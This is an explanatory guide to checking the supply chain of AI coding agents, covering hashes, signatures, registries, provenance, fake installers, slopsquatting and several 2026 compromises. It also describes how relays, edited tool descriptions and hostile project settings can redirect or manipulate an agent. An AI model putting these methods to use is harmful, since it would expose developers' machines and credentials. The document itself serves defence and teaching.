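# Verifying which AI agent you are actually running

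## What an AI agent consists of and what can be verified

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages. The model itself only produces output, mostly text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the model's prompts, runs the tools specified in its replies, and holds the permissions. Users can extend the harness with add-ons (plugins, skills and tool servers). The model usually runs on another company's computers, which the harness reaches over the internet. Verifying an agent means gathering evidence that each of these parts matches its name.

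The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent's parts may come from different suppliers who update them independently. This makes an agent harder to check than a single program. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) adds that a user decides once to trust an agent and then relies on that decision at every request, even though a dependency, a tool or the model's address may have changed since.

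An agent's name alone is weak evidence of which agent you are running. According to Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October 2026, the Cursor code editor's extension marketplace carried a malicious version of Anthropic's coding agent under the agent's real name. Anthropic had not developed this version, which affected at most 5,000 users.

### The parts of one ordinary setup

Suppose a developer installs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an extension in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. She adds a plugin that reviews code and a tool server that looks up entries in a bug tracker. She buys access to the model through a relay, so one of her settings files contains the relay's address. The relay is a third party that forwards her requests to a model of its choosing, which writes the answers.

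Anthropic supplies the extension and can change it with every release, as can anyone who gains the ability to publish under Anthropic's name. Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* explains that an extension has the same permissions as the editor, so it can read and write files, make network requests, start other programs and modify workspace settings. A fake extension can therefore use the developer's access to do damage without an AI model.

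The plugin comes from an outside author and can contain skills (written instructions for the model), hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments) and its own tool servers. Kapner (2026) warns in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that installing a plugin gives third-party code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, and that most developers install plugins without reading any of the source. Installing a plugin also installs any other plugins its author has declared as dependencies. Anthropic turns automatic updates on by default for most of its official marketplaces and off for third-party ones, so whether a plugin later changes without user action depends on where it came from.

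A tool server is a program that gives the agent extra actions, commonly through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. It also supplies a written description of each tool, which the model reads when deciding what to call. *Five Primitives* singles out these descriptions as a weak spot because editing one changes the agent's behaviour without changing the code or version number, and conventional supply-chain tools do not examine them. If the server runs on its supplier's machine, the supplier can edit the descriptions at any time. A fake server receives whatever the agent sends to it and can also influence how the agent uses its other tools.

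People other than the developer can change the settings Claude Code uses. Anthropic describes separate settings files for the user, for the project (shared with everyone who copies it), for one user within one project, and for the organisation. When files set the same key, the organisation's value overrides the others, and a value that a colleague commits to the shared project file overrides the developer's general preference. Claude Code applies most edits to a running session without a restart. For the editor extension, Anthropic recommends putting the relay's address and credential in the editor's own user settings, which are therefore another place to check.

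If the address to which an agent sends its requests is false, every prompt goes to a stranger. Claude Code asks the developer to confirm that she trusts a project before it applies some of that project's settings. But GCVE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that versions before 2.0.65 began sending requests before asking for this confirmation. A hostile project could therefore redirect the requests, and potentially the developer's access key, to an address the project's author chose.

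The relay's operator can change its behaviour at any moment without touching the developer's machine. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how prompts, tool definitions, tool outputs, credentials and the model's proposed actions pass through a relay in readable form. A coding agent carries out those actions with the developer's authority, so an operator who rewrites one can run a command on the developer's computer. The threat model in *VeriRouter* (2026) includes a less dramatic, commercial abuse, in which a relay cuts its costs while charging for the advertised service.

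The last component is the model, which its provider can update or reconfigure without changing its name. A weaker substitute would give worse answers, and a malicious one could propose harmful actions, which the harness would run if its permissions allowed them.

It is hard to tell from the finished work which components an agent used. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) observes that a commit, the saved record of a code change, does not identify the model, harness, tools and servers used to produce it. A malicious tool or an unapproved model can alter the result without leaving a trace in the changed lines.

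### Four separate questions

When the developer asks whether she is "really running Claude Code", she could mean any of four things:

- Who published this? The answer is a person or organisation, or at least an account or a key.
- Are the bytes unchanged? Here she compares her copy with a reference copy, whoever made it.
- Was it built from the stated source? Publishers usually distribute a package that a build system has produced from human-readable source code, so someone can publish clean source and a different package. Build provenance, a signed record of the source and the build system, addresses this.
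- Did the named model produce the answer? This concerns an event on a remote machine, and no inspection of the files on her own computer can settle it.

One of these questions can have a good answer while another has a bad one. If Cursor's marketplace had published a hash of the malicious extension, every download would have matched it. A genuine extension with intact bytes and a clean build can still send prompts to a relay that returns answers from the wrong model.

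### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same file always gives the same value, and a small change to the file gives a very different one. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 256 bits, which people write as 64 hexadecimal digits. Take two tiny files, one containing only the word "hello" and the other only "Hello":

```
hello   2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
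Hello   185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

The files differ in a single bit, but their hashes look unrelated. To check a download, the developer computes the file's hash on her own machine and compares it with the one the publisher posted. If the publisher posted the first hash and she gets the second, she does not have the published file.

Comparing hashes is reliable only if nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. This is no longer true of MD5, an older hash function. An ordinary computer can produce two different files with the same MD5 hash in seconds, so a dishonest publisher can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one that share a hash. Matching the hash of a file that somebody else made is much harder. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

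A matching hash shows only that two copies are identical. The reference hash needs to come from a trustworthy source separate from the download, because an intruder who can replace a file on a web page can probably also replace a hash posted on the same page.

### Signatures and certificates

A public-key signature partly fixes that weakness. The publisher generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. To sign a file, the publisher computes its hash *h* = H(file) and then a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *h*). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, H(file), *s*), which succeeds only if somebody with the private key signed that exact hash. An intruder who controls the download page but lacks the private key cannot produce a valid *s* for an altered file.

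Snyk, a security company, offers both checks for its command-line program. It posts a signed list of hashes. The user checks the downloaded file's hash against the list, then verifies the list's signature with Snyk's public key, which she identifies by a 40-digit fingerprint in Snyk's instructions. She still has to trust that the fingerprint belongs to Snyk. This is better than having to trust each file, because files change with every release while a key can stay the same for years, and she can look up its fingerprint in more than one place.

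The assurance a signature gives depends on whose key made it. In the example setup, according to Microsoft, the marketplace signs every extension when it is published, and the editor checks that signature at installation. This check shows the developer that the package arrived as the marketplace released it, but not that Anthropic approved it. If an intruder published through Anthropic's account and passed the marketplace's scans, the marketplace would sign that package too. No signature can distinguish a publisher from a thief who has copied the publisher's private key.

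A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a given public key belongs to a given name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities whose statements they accept. For websites the name is usually a domain, and the authority may check only that the applicant controls it, so a site at a misspelled version of a company's domain can hold a valid certificate. Aas (2015), then head of the nonprofit behind the authority Let's Encrypt, wrote in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that a certificate based on this check "says nothing else about a site's content or who runs it". He thought authorities were badly placed to police content, partly because an attacker refused by one can go to another. Let's Encrypt checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites for some years, but stopped in January 2019.

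### Registries

A registry is a service that lets people download packages, extensions or add-ons by name. Users don't have to handle keys and hashes, but they rely on the registry to connect each name with the right publisher. Whoever controls the account that publishes under a name largely decides what the next download contains.

Registries do check submissions. Microsoft scans each new extension and update for malware, runs it in an isolated environment, and removes confirmed malicious extensions from users' machines. It also blocks names that users could easily mistake for those of a popular publisher (Microsoft, 2025). The Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* describes plans for similar checks at another extension registry, including a quarantine for suspicious uploads.

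The blue check mark beside a publisher's name means only that the publisher has proved ownership of a domain and has been in good standing on the marketplace for at least six months. In 2024 the security firm Koi complained that a publisher could earn the badge with a five-dollar domain. Koi also found that the source repository shown on an extension's page came from the uploaded package, and that nobody verified that the publisher owned the repository or that the package matched the code in it. The lack of repository checks probably matters more to a careful user, who may read the linked source and assume that it is the extension's actual code. None of the protections that Microsoft now lists compares a package with its stated source.

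### What a secure web connection proves

The extension sends model requests to a network address called an endpoint, normally over TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) defines the current standard. TLS authenticates the server, prevents anyone other than the two ends of the connection from reading the data, and lets them detect any alteration in transit.

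The opening exchange usually starts with the harness sending a random value and one half of a key agreement. The server replies with its own half, and both sides use the two halves to compute the same secret keys. The server then sends its certificate and a signature over the messages so far, made with the certificate's private key. The harness checks that an accepted authority issued the certificate, that the certificate's domain matches the address the harness meant to reach, and that the signature is valid. The certificate is public, so an impostor can copy it, but they can't make the signature without the private key.

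If the settings file contains the relay's address, the harness connects to the relay, the certificate matches the relay's domain, and every check passes. The relay decrypts the request, opens a second TLS connection to a model provider, and later returns an answer over the first. Even if both connections are secure, TLS does not protect the data inside the relay. Xie and colleagues note that the agent cannot verify from outside whether it received the provider's exact response or a substitute.

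Connecting directly to the provider's domain removes the relay but still doesn't verify which model is running. TLS authenticates the provider's server, but the model is selected behind that server, after authentication. The model's name is only text sent over the encrypted connection, and TLS doesn't check whether it is accurate.

The name shown in Claude Code's model menu may not identify the model that answers. Claude Code can request a list of models from a gateway, a server between the harness and the provider. According to Anthropic's documentation, the menu accepts entries whose identifier begins with "claude" or "anthropic" and displays the name that the gateway supplies. A dishonest relay can meet that condition by choosing its labels. In the terminal version, the `/status` command displays the address in use, which is good evidence of where requests go but doesn't show what answers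 them. Hardware attestation, a statement signed by a chip about the software loaded on a machine, can provide further evidence, though Xie and colleagues caution that it establishes which code is running, not that the code is harmless.

### The evidence for each part

| Part | Claim | Evidence available to the developer | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor extension | This is Anthropic's Claude Code | Publisher name, check mark, marketplace signature | Whether an intruder used the publisher's account; whether the package matches its stated source |
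| Plugin | This is the named author's plugin and does what its page describes | Marketplace of origin, list of components, any source files she can read | What its hooks do when they run; what its dependencies and the next update contain |
| Tool server | The tools do what their descriptions promise | The descriptions; for a remote server, a certificate for its domain | Which code the server runs; later edits to the descriptions |
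| Settings file | Requests go to the intended endpoint | The address in the file and in `/status`; the edit history of a shared project file | Who operates the address; whether someone changes it later |
| Relay | It passes requests and answers on unaltered | A valid certificate for the relay's domain | Whether the operator reads, stores or rewrites the traffic, and which model it calls |
| Model | The named model wrote this answer | The name in the menu and in the response | Which model ran, in which version and with what alterations |

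## Getting the program from the right place

The first check comes before the download. Its purpose is to establish that the name, the publisher and the download address belong to the intended maker. The developer from the example can do it in three steps:

1. Start from the maker's own site, by typing its address or using a bookmark.
2. Copy the exact package name or installation command from the maker's documentation.
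3. Open the entry in the registry and confirm that the publisher is the one the maker names.

A developer who searches a registry first gets whatever people have uploaded under similar names and has to choose by appearance. If she starts from Anthropic's documentation, she only has to compare the listing's identifier with the one given there. The editor extension's identifier is `Anthropic.claude-code`, where the publisher comes before the dot and the extension name after it, and both must match.

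She does need to know the maker's domain already, but she can find it on an invoice or in an existing account. If she hasn't dealt with the maker before, the best she can do is probably to find two unrelated sources that give the same domain.

This check does not cover the file's contents. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace had the correct identifier.

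### Fake installation pages

Many makers of command-line tools ask users to paste a command into a terminal that downloads a script and immediately runs it. The user doesn't see the script before it runs, so her safety depends on the address in the command.

In March 2026 Push Security's *InstallFix* described near-exact copies of the Claude Code installation page, with the same layout, branding and sidebar. The only meaningful difference was in the commands, which fetched malware that steals saved passwords, cookies and session tokens. Clicking everything else on the fake pages led to the real site, so a victim could carry on without noticing anything wrong. The criminals bought Google ads that appeared above the genuine result for searches such as "Claude Code install".

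Other groups pushed fake pages to the top of ordinary search results instead of using ads. EclecticIQ, a threat research company, found such pages for Claude Code and for Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool for the terminal. The criminals began setting up the domains in early March 2026 and probably aimed them at users in the United States and Britain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Gemini and Claude Code Sites Spread Infostealers Through SEO Poisoning*. Trend Micro found that criminals were offering fake "leaked" copies of Claude Code within 24 hours after Anthropic accidentally exposed its source code on 31 March. Nobody can apply the first check to a leaked copy, because the maker has no page for it.

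The campaigns continued through the year. *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported redirects from Bing as well as Google ads in October. In November the security company Cato Networks described ads for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Homebrew (a tool for installing software on Macs) that ran under the names of real but unrelated businesses. One was a nutrition company, according to *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (ThreatRoundup, 2026). Cato suspects that criminals had hijacked the advertisers' accounts but can't prove it. Some visitors who clicked the ads saw only harmless content, which would make the pages harder for a reviewer to catch.

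A page on the right domain can still be fake. TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide* describes an August 2026 case in which the security company Huntress found a fake guide on a genuine claude.ai address. Criminals had published it through the site's public sharing feature and promoted it with a Google ad. TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex* reports that fake Codex pages appeared on Google Sites, where anyone can publish. The developer therefore has to check that the page is the maker's documentation and not a user's contribution, and then read the address inside the command. Some of the fake commands that Push Security collected encoded this address to hide it, so she shouldn't run a command if she can't read the address it uses.

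Nobody has published a reliable number of victims. The available figures count pages and campaigns:

- Straiker, a security company, identified more than 30 domains imitating Claude Code within about 40 days, and fake pages for at least five other products. It also cites a sweep that found over 88 "indicators", but an indicator can be any technical trace of an attack, so this should not be read as 88 domains.
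- Cohen (2026) counted at least 20 malware campaigns against AI tools between February 2025 and March 2026. This total includes video generators and chat services as well as coding agents.
- Push Security mentions an earlier set of malicious pages on claude.ai that received over 15,000 views before their removal. Some unknown fraction of those viewers ran the command.

The pages seem at least to have been easy to find. In *Possible ACR Stealer From Page Impersonating Claude*, Duncan (2026) independently reported in May that he had "reliably" reached such pages through Google ads over several weeks. They generally showed instructions for the visitor's operating system, whether Mac or Windows.

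### Typosquatting

Typosquatting means registering a name similar to a well-known one so that people type or choose it by mistake. It is much older than AI agents. On 19 July 2017 a user of npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, uploaded a batch of packages with names close to popular ones. The most successful was `crossenv`, an imitation of `cross-env`. When installed, it copied the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to an outside server. Another user reported this to npm on 1 August, and npm removed about 40 packages. By then `crossenv` had 679 downloads, though npm estimated that at most 50 were real installations.

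Attackers used the same trick on AI tools as soon as the tools became popular. On 29 January 2025, during the first wave of interest in the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, someone uploaded `deepseeek` and `deepseekai` to PyPI, the main registry for Python. Both packages collected environment variables. The uploader's account was created in June 2023 and had no other activity. Positive Technologies, a security company, reported the packages to PyPI, which quarantined both 29 minutes after the first one appeared. People and automated tools had downloaded them 222 times, 36 of them through Python's installer and a mirroring program and the rest by browser and other means.

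Careful typing would have protected a user from `deepseeek` but not from `deepseekai`, which is spelled correctly and looks like an official package name. This is why the second step is to copy the name rather than guess it.

### Extension names that nobody had claimed

Sometimes a program the user already trusts supplies the wrong name. Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae are AI code editors based on Visual Studio Code. Microsoft's licence bars them from its extension marketplace, so they use Open VSX, the Eclipse Foundation's registry. But their makers had copied Microsoft's built-in list of recommended extensions, and some of those extensions did not exist on Open VSX, where anyone could have registered the missing names.

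Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* explains how malware could have reached users through an editor's extension recommendations. The editor recommended a PostgreSQL extension to developers who had PostgreSQL installed, even if they hadn't searched for one. It made similar recommendations when they opened certain configuration files. An attacker only needed to publish malware under the recommended extension's name.

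Koi registered six of the names itself and uploaded empty placeholders. It gave them no icons and described them as placeholders, yet over 1,000 developers installed them, including more than 500 who installed the PostgreSQL one. Koi reports no malicious use of the gap, but these developers would have been exposed if an attacker had registered those names first.

Koi reported the problem to the editors' makers in late November 2025. Cursor fixed it by 1 December. Google twice closed the report as not worth fixing before accepting it on 26 November, removed 13 extensions from its list a month later, and marked the problem as fixed on 1 January 2026. Windsurf never replied. The repair at the registry probably mattered more, because it protects users of all these editors even if a maker leaves its list unchanged. The Eclipse Foundation worked with Koi to verify the remaining recommended names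 and remove unofficial contributors from them.

### Package names that language models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for a model to send users to it, which researchers call slopsquatting. The risk is greater with a coding agent because the agent may run the installation command itself.

In the main study, *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) gave 16 models two sets of programming tasks, one taken from Stack Overflow questions and one written by a language model from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. To find out which packages each sample needed, the researchers read its installation commands and asked the model twice, once with the code and once with the original task. They then looked up every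 package name in January 2024 lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) were not on the lists. These included 205,474 different names. The commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, compared with 21.7% for the open-source models. The true rates may be higher because an invented name that an attacker had already registered would have counted as real.

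An attacker benefits most from names that come up repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The model repeated 43% of the names in all ten runs and 39% in none. So an attacker could collect a large share of these names in advance.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same tasks to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November he checked the package names against the live registries. The models had invented between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. He has withdrawn the higher figures in earlier versions of the paper, which counted some correct code as wrong because the name in an import line can differ from the package's name. Python code that imports `cv2`, for example, needs the package `opencv-python`. A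 user who copies a name from an import line can make the same mistake.

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models perform about as well as the commercial models of 2024. The comparison is inexact because he took package names only from installation commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models for package names. He also did not test agents that can look packages up, and stronger models have come out since. The rate for an up-to-date agent with access to a registry could be much lower.

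His other results are more useful for judging the danger. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so one registration could catch users of several companies' models. More than half of these names were one character away from a real package's name, so models also make the kind of mistake that typosquatters exploit. But people registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and Churilov could confirm malware in only one of them. His accidental publication of the shared names in April did not visibly speed up registrations, although his sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware in the past.

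*Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own computer, found that half of the package names the models invented were already on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough. The developer has to trace a suggested name back to the documentation of the project it supposedly belongs to.

### Download counts, stars and badges

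Download counts are a poor guide for a user who is unsure about a package, because machines produce many of the downloads. Mirrors, servers that keep copies of a registry, fetch new packages automatically, and npm said this usually gives any public package 30 to 40 downloads. Each new version adds more, and the 16 versions of `crossenv` explain most of its 679 downloads. Even real installations may only reflect a prominent recommendation, as with Koi's empty placeholders.

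Stars on the code-hosting site GitHub are weak evidence that a package is genuine. They belong to a source repository, not the package, so where a registry doesn't verify repository links, a fake package can link to the genuine project's repository and appear to have its stars. Starring a project also takes one click from a free account.

On Microsoft's marketplace, a verified badge confirms only that the publisher controls a domain and has been in good standing for a period, so the developer still has to check that the domain is Anthropic's. A missing badge or a very low install count can be a reason to look more closely, but neither a badge nor a high count can replace comparing the listing with the maker's documentation.

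### What registries do about lookalike names

After the `crossenv` incident, npm said it was considering automatic checks for names very close to existing ones. It now rejects a new name that differs from an existing one only in punctuation, a rule that would have stopped `crossenv`. PyPI ignores capitalization when comparing names and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as the same. It also keeps a list of prohibited names. When Churilov sent PyPI his earlier list of over 100 invented Python names, its security team replied that these rules left 41 open to registration.

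npm also offers scopes, which are prefixes such as the `@ember` in `@ember/service`. Only the owner of a scope can publish under it, so an outsider cannot claim an invented name inside a scope that belongs to someone else. For the user this reduces the third step to checking one prefix, though she still has to get the prefix from the maker. And when npm removes malware, it can put a placeholder under the same name to keep others from taking it. Thirteen of the 23 names with a malware history in Churilov's study had such placeholders.

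Neither npm nor PyPI reviews a newcomer's first upload before publishing it, according to Churilov. Both rely largely on someone noticing a malicious package afterwards, and a plausible new name like `deepseekai` doesn't break the spelling rules.

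## Checking that a download is the publisher's own build

A developer can find the right listing and still download a file that someone other than the publisher made. This happened twice within three weeks in autumn 2026, first with Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace and then with Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. Both files were malicious, but they had the correct name and came from the usual place.

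A publisher's signature can expose such a file, provided that intruders cannot sign too. That is hard to guarantee with a conventional key, because the publisher has to keep it secret for years, yet a build server that signs releases automatically needs access to it. Sigstore, a free signing service hosted by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lets publishers sign without keeping a key.

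### Signing with a key that lasts ten minutes

Suppose a publisher builds its releases on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. A workflow, a file in the project's repository, lists the steps of the build. Signing a release with Sigstore then goes as follows:

1. The build job generates a new pair of keys in memory.
2. It asks GitHub for an identity token, a short message in which GitHub confirms the repository, workflow and commit that the job is running from.
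3. It sends the token and the new public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
4. The job computes the file's hash and signs it with the private key.
5. It sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and receives proof that the log contains them.
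6. It discards the private key.

An intruder who breaks in an hour later finds no key to steal. The signature stays useful long after the certificate expires, because a timestamp from the log or a separate time server shows that it was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

The user's software has to check that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the timestamp falls within the certificate's lifetime, and that the signature matches the file. It also has to check that the identity in the certificate is the one the user expects. This last check matters most, because anyone with a GitHub account can get a genuine Fulcio certificate for their own workflow. A valid Sigstore signature from an unknown repository is therefore no evidence that Anthropic or Microsoft made the file.

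### What the public log adds

A transparency log is a public list to which its operator can only add. Rekor and similar logs enforce this with a tree of hashes. For four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values, the log computes:

```
h_ab = H( H(a) ‖ H(b) )
h_cd = H( H(c) ‖ H(d) )
root = H( h_ab ‖ h_cd )
```

The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator supplies only H(*d*) and h_ab. The user's software computes H(*c*) from its own copy, combines it with those two values, and compares the result with the published root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged, so the operator can't secretly delete or rewrite an entry if anyone has kept an earlier root.

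The log records malicious releases just as it records legitimate ones. Its main benefit is that publishers can check it for signatures in their name that they did not make. This helps only if someone is watching the log, and the attack on Microsoft's toolkit lasted less than an hour, so only an automatic alert would have been fast enough.

### Trusted publishing

Signing a file and uploading it to a registry are separate steps, and attackers often target the upload. Maintainers have traditionally uploaded packages with an API token, in effect a long password stored in their build system. Anyone who copies the token can publish under the project's name.

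In May 2026 someone uploaded three malicious versions of `durabletask`, an official Microsoft package for Python, within 35 minutes. The package has over 400,000 downloads a month, according to the security company StepSecurity. Upwind (2026) found that the project published its releases with a reusable token stored at GitHub, and suggested that theft of the token might explain the uploads. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, by Read (2026) of the security company Wiz, gives the theft as the cause.

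Trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023 and npm in 2025, removes the need for a stored token. The maintainer tells the registry once which repository and workflow may publish the package. At each release, the workflow sends the registry an identity token from GitHub, and the registry checks it against the registered details. If they match, the registry issues a short-lived upload credential, which on PyPI expires after 15 minutes.

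This protects the publisher's side but by itself gives the user nothing to check. It also doesn't disable old tokens, which keep working until someone revokes them, and on PyPI a person who takes over a maintainer's account can create a new one.

### Build provenance and the SLSA levels

Build provenance, the signed record of a file's source and build system, gives the user something to check. For an invented package, the main contents of the record would look like this:

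```
file       example-agent-1.4.0.tgz, SHA-256 9f2c...
source     github.com/example/agent, commit 41d7...
workflow   .github/workflows/release.yml
builder    GitHub Actions, GitHub's own machines
```

The developer can use this record to confirm that the hash matches her file, that the repository is the one the maker's documentation links to, and that the commit exists in that repository. This addresses a problem Koi found on extension marketplaces, where a package could name somebody else's repository as its source.

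How far she can rely on the record depends on how hard it is to forge. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification published by OpenSSF, grades builds on this:

| Build level | Requirement | What a forger would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There is no record to forge |
| 1 | The publisher supplies provenance, which may be unsigned | Write a false record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance | Interfere with the build service or with a job running on it |
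| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of reach of the build steps | Find a serious flaw in the build service |

GitHub rates its ordinary build records at SLSA build level 2, and projects can reach level 3 by moving the build into a shared workflow that individual projects can't alter. These levels concern only the path from source to file, so a package with a high level can still contain malware that somebody added to the source.

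Registries call any signed statement of this kind an "attestation", but there are different types. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) distinguishes PyPI's publish attestations, which are evidence of how a file reached the registry, from SLSA build provenance. PyPI now shows attestations on a security tab for each project. OpenSSF funded the redesign after interviews showed that less experienced users often lacked the context to interpret the technical details, and that most users cared more about a package's usefulness than its security.

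### What installers check and what the user has to run

By default the common installers only compare the file's hash, normally with one from the same registry, and don't ask who built the file.

| What she installs | Default check | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| npm package | Hash from the registry or from her lock file | `npm audit signatures` |
| Python package | Hash from the registry or from her lock file | `pypi-attestations verify pypi --repository REPO FILE` |
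| File from a GitHub release | None | `gh attestation verify FILE --repo OWNER/NAME` |
| VS Code extension | The marketplace's signature | Comparison with a copy from a second source |
| Container image (a program packed with everything it needs) | The image's hash | `cosign verify`, with the expected identity and its issuer |
| Mac or Windows program | The developer's signature, for many downloads but not all | `codesign` on a Mac, `Get-AuthenticodeSignature` on Windows |

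A lock file is a list of exact versions and hashes that an installer saves so that later installations get the same files. It protects well against a new malicious release, but it can't help if the developer creates the lock file while that release is the latest version.

`npm audit signatures` verifies provenance when a package has it, but doesn't fail packages without it. It also checks packages that are already on the machine, when an installation script may already have run. The commands for PyPI and GitHub check a file before installation, but the user must name the repository she expects it to come from. She should take that name from the maker's documentation, because a name copied from the provenance record would always match the record.

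The last row of the table matters for command-line agents. A Mac checks programs that a browser has downloaded, but a script run in the terminal can usually fetch and start a program without triggering that check. Anthropic signs the Mac and Windows versions of Claude Code, so the developer can check the signature herself. The signer's name should be Anthropic's, because a valid signature in another name proves only that its owner had a certificate.

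Few people will do any of this for every package. The company Bloom Security studied AI agents in dozens of organisations and found that they install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and up to about 350 on a developer's (reported in Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*). These figures exclude the other packages that those packages bring with them. It makes sense to check the agent itself by hand and leave the rest to rules that software enforces. For example, the installer pnpm has a setting (`trustPolicy: no-downgrade`) that refuses a new version if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of earlier versions.

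### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served modified copies of Anthropic's extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. The malicious code tried to install a lasting backdoor for remote access. Cursor found that errors in the code and missing administrator rights would have stopped the remote login on most machines. The extension still added the attacker's login key and sent out details about the computer.

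Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company later added 2.1.312. Anyone with 2.1.312 who checked it against the first notice would have wrongly concluded that they were safe. Up to 5,000 users requested the affected cached versions that day, and Cursor says they "potentially" received the malicious build.

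The package carried Anthropic's identifier, so it was natural to suspect at first that someone had broken into Anthropic's publisher account. *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026), published the next day by the security company Socket, compared the initial claims about the extension's distribution with registry records. Cursor's own investigation then suggested that the problem did not originate with Anthropic. Microsoft reported that Anthropic had confirmed its systems were not compromised, and that neither the extension in Microsoft's marketplace nor the npm package was affected. The developer in the running example uses Microsoft's editor, so they would have received the genuine extension.

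On 13 November Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traced the attack back to Fireworks AI, a company that trained and ran models for Cursor:

1. Cursor had issued Fireworks an access key, which Fireworks exposed.
2. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions from storage that the two companies shared. A few of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed.
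3. With those credentials the attacker entered several online services that Cursor's staff used, and found more credentials there.
4. One of these allowed the attacker to place files directly in the cache from which the marketplace served extensions.

A cache stores copies of files so that a service can deliver them quickly. Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from the Open VSX registry, which never hosted the malware. The attacker replaced the files after they had left Open VSX, so its checks on publishers and uploads could not detect the change.

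The secure connection triggered no warning because it led to Cursor's real server. The editor's signature didn't help either. Cursor found that its release signing keys were not exposed, but signatures made with those keys authenticate only the editor, not the extensions it downloads.

The editor would have caught the swap if it had required the extension to come with a signature from Anthropic or Open VSX that could not be forged using the cache's write credential. Without such a check, a user could have downloaded the same version from Open VSX and compared the two packages. The hashes would have differed, as would the file `extension.js`, which contained the attacker's malicious code. The absence of that version from Open VSX would also have been a warning. Hardly anyone does this for a routine update, so the editor should do the checking.

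### Microsoft's agent-framework

Microsoft Agent Framework is a toolkit for building AI agents. Its Python package, `agent-framework`, gets almost 200,000 downloads a month. On 17 November 2026, someone uploaded two versions to PyPI with malicious code that stole passwords, access keys and other credentials. The code ran whenever Python started in an affected environment, even if no program used the toolkit.

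*agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports StepSecurity's timings. The attacker uploaded version 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC, and PyPI quarantined it at 21:06. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which PyPI quarantined at 21:16. The two versions were available for about 39 minutes in total. The second upload shows that quarantining the first release had not removed the attacker's ability to publish.

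Nobody has published the number of installations. The stolen data went to a free web service that, according to Read, captured at most 50 requests. The attacker therefore probably received data from no more than 50 victims, though one request from a company's build server could expose a great deal.

Read lists several differences from a normal release, all of them visible without running the package:

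- Microsoft's source repository had no tag for 1.26.1. A tag is a label that marks the commit from which a version was made.
- Genuine releases come as a ready-to-install package and a source archive. Version 1.26.1 had no source archive.
- Microsoft publishes a companion package, `agent-framework-core`, with the same version number each time. The malicious release still depended on version 1.26.0 of it.

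These signs suggested that someone had bypassed the normal release process. Cornelißen reports that the security company Aikido also found signs that someone had unpacked a genuine package, altered it by hand and uploaded it again. Keeping the real companion package helped the attacker because programs that used the toolkit continued to work normally.

The missing tag was the best of the three signs. An attacker who can upload to PyPI can easily add a source archive, but creating a tag requires access to the repository. Even so, honest developers sometimes forget a tag or change their habits, so a user who sees one of these signs should hold off installing and ask the maintainers. The tag check also depends on the repository being available. Microsoft's repository went offline on the day of the attack, and after that users could not look up the tag of any version.

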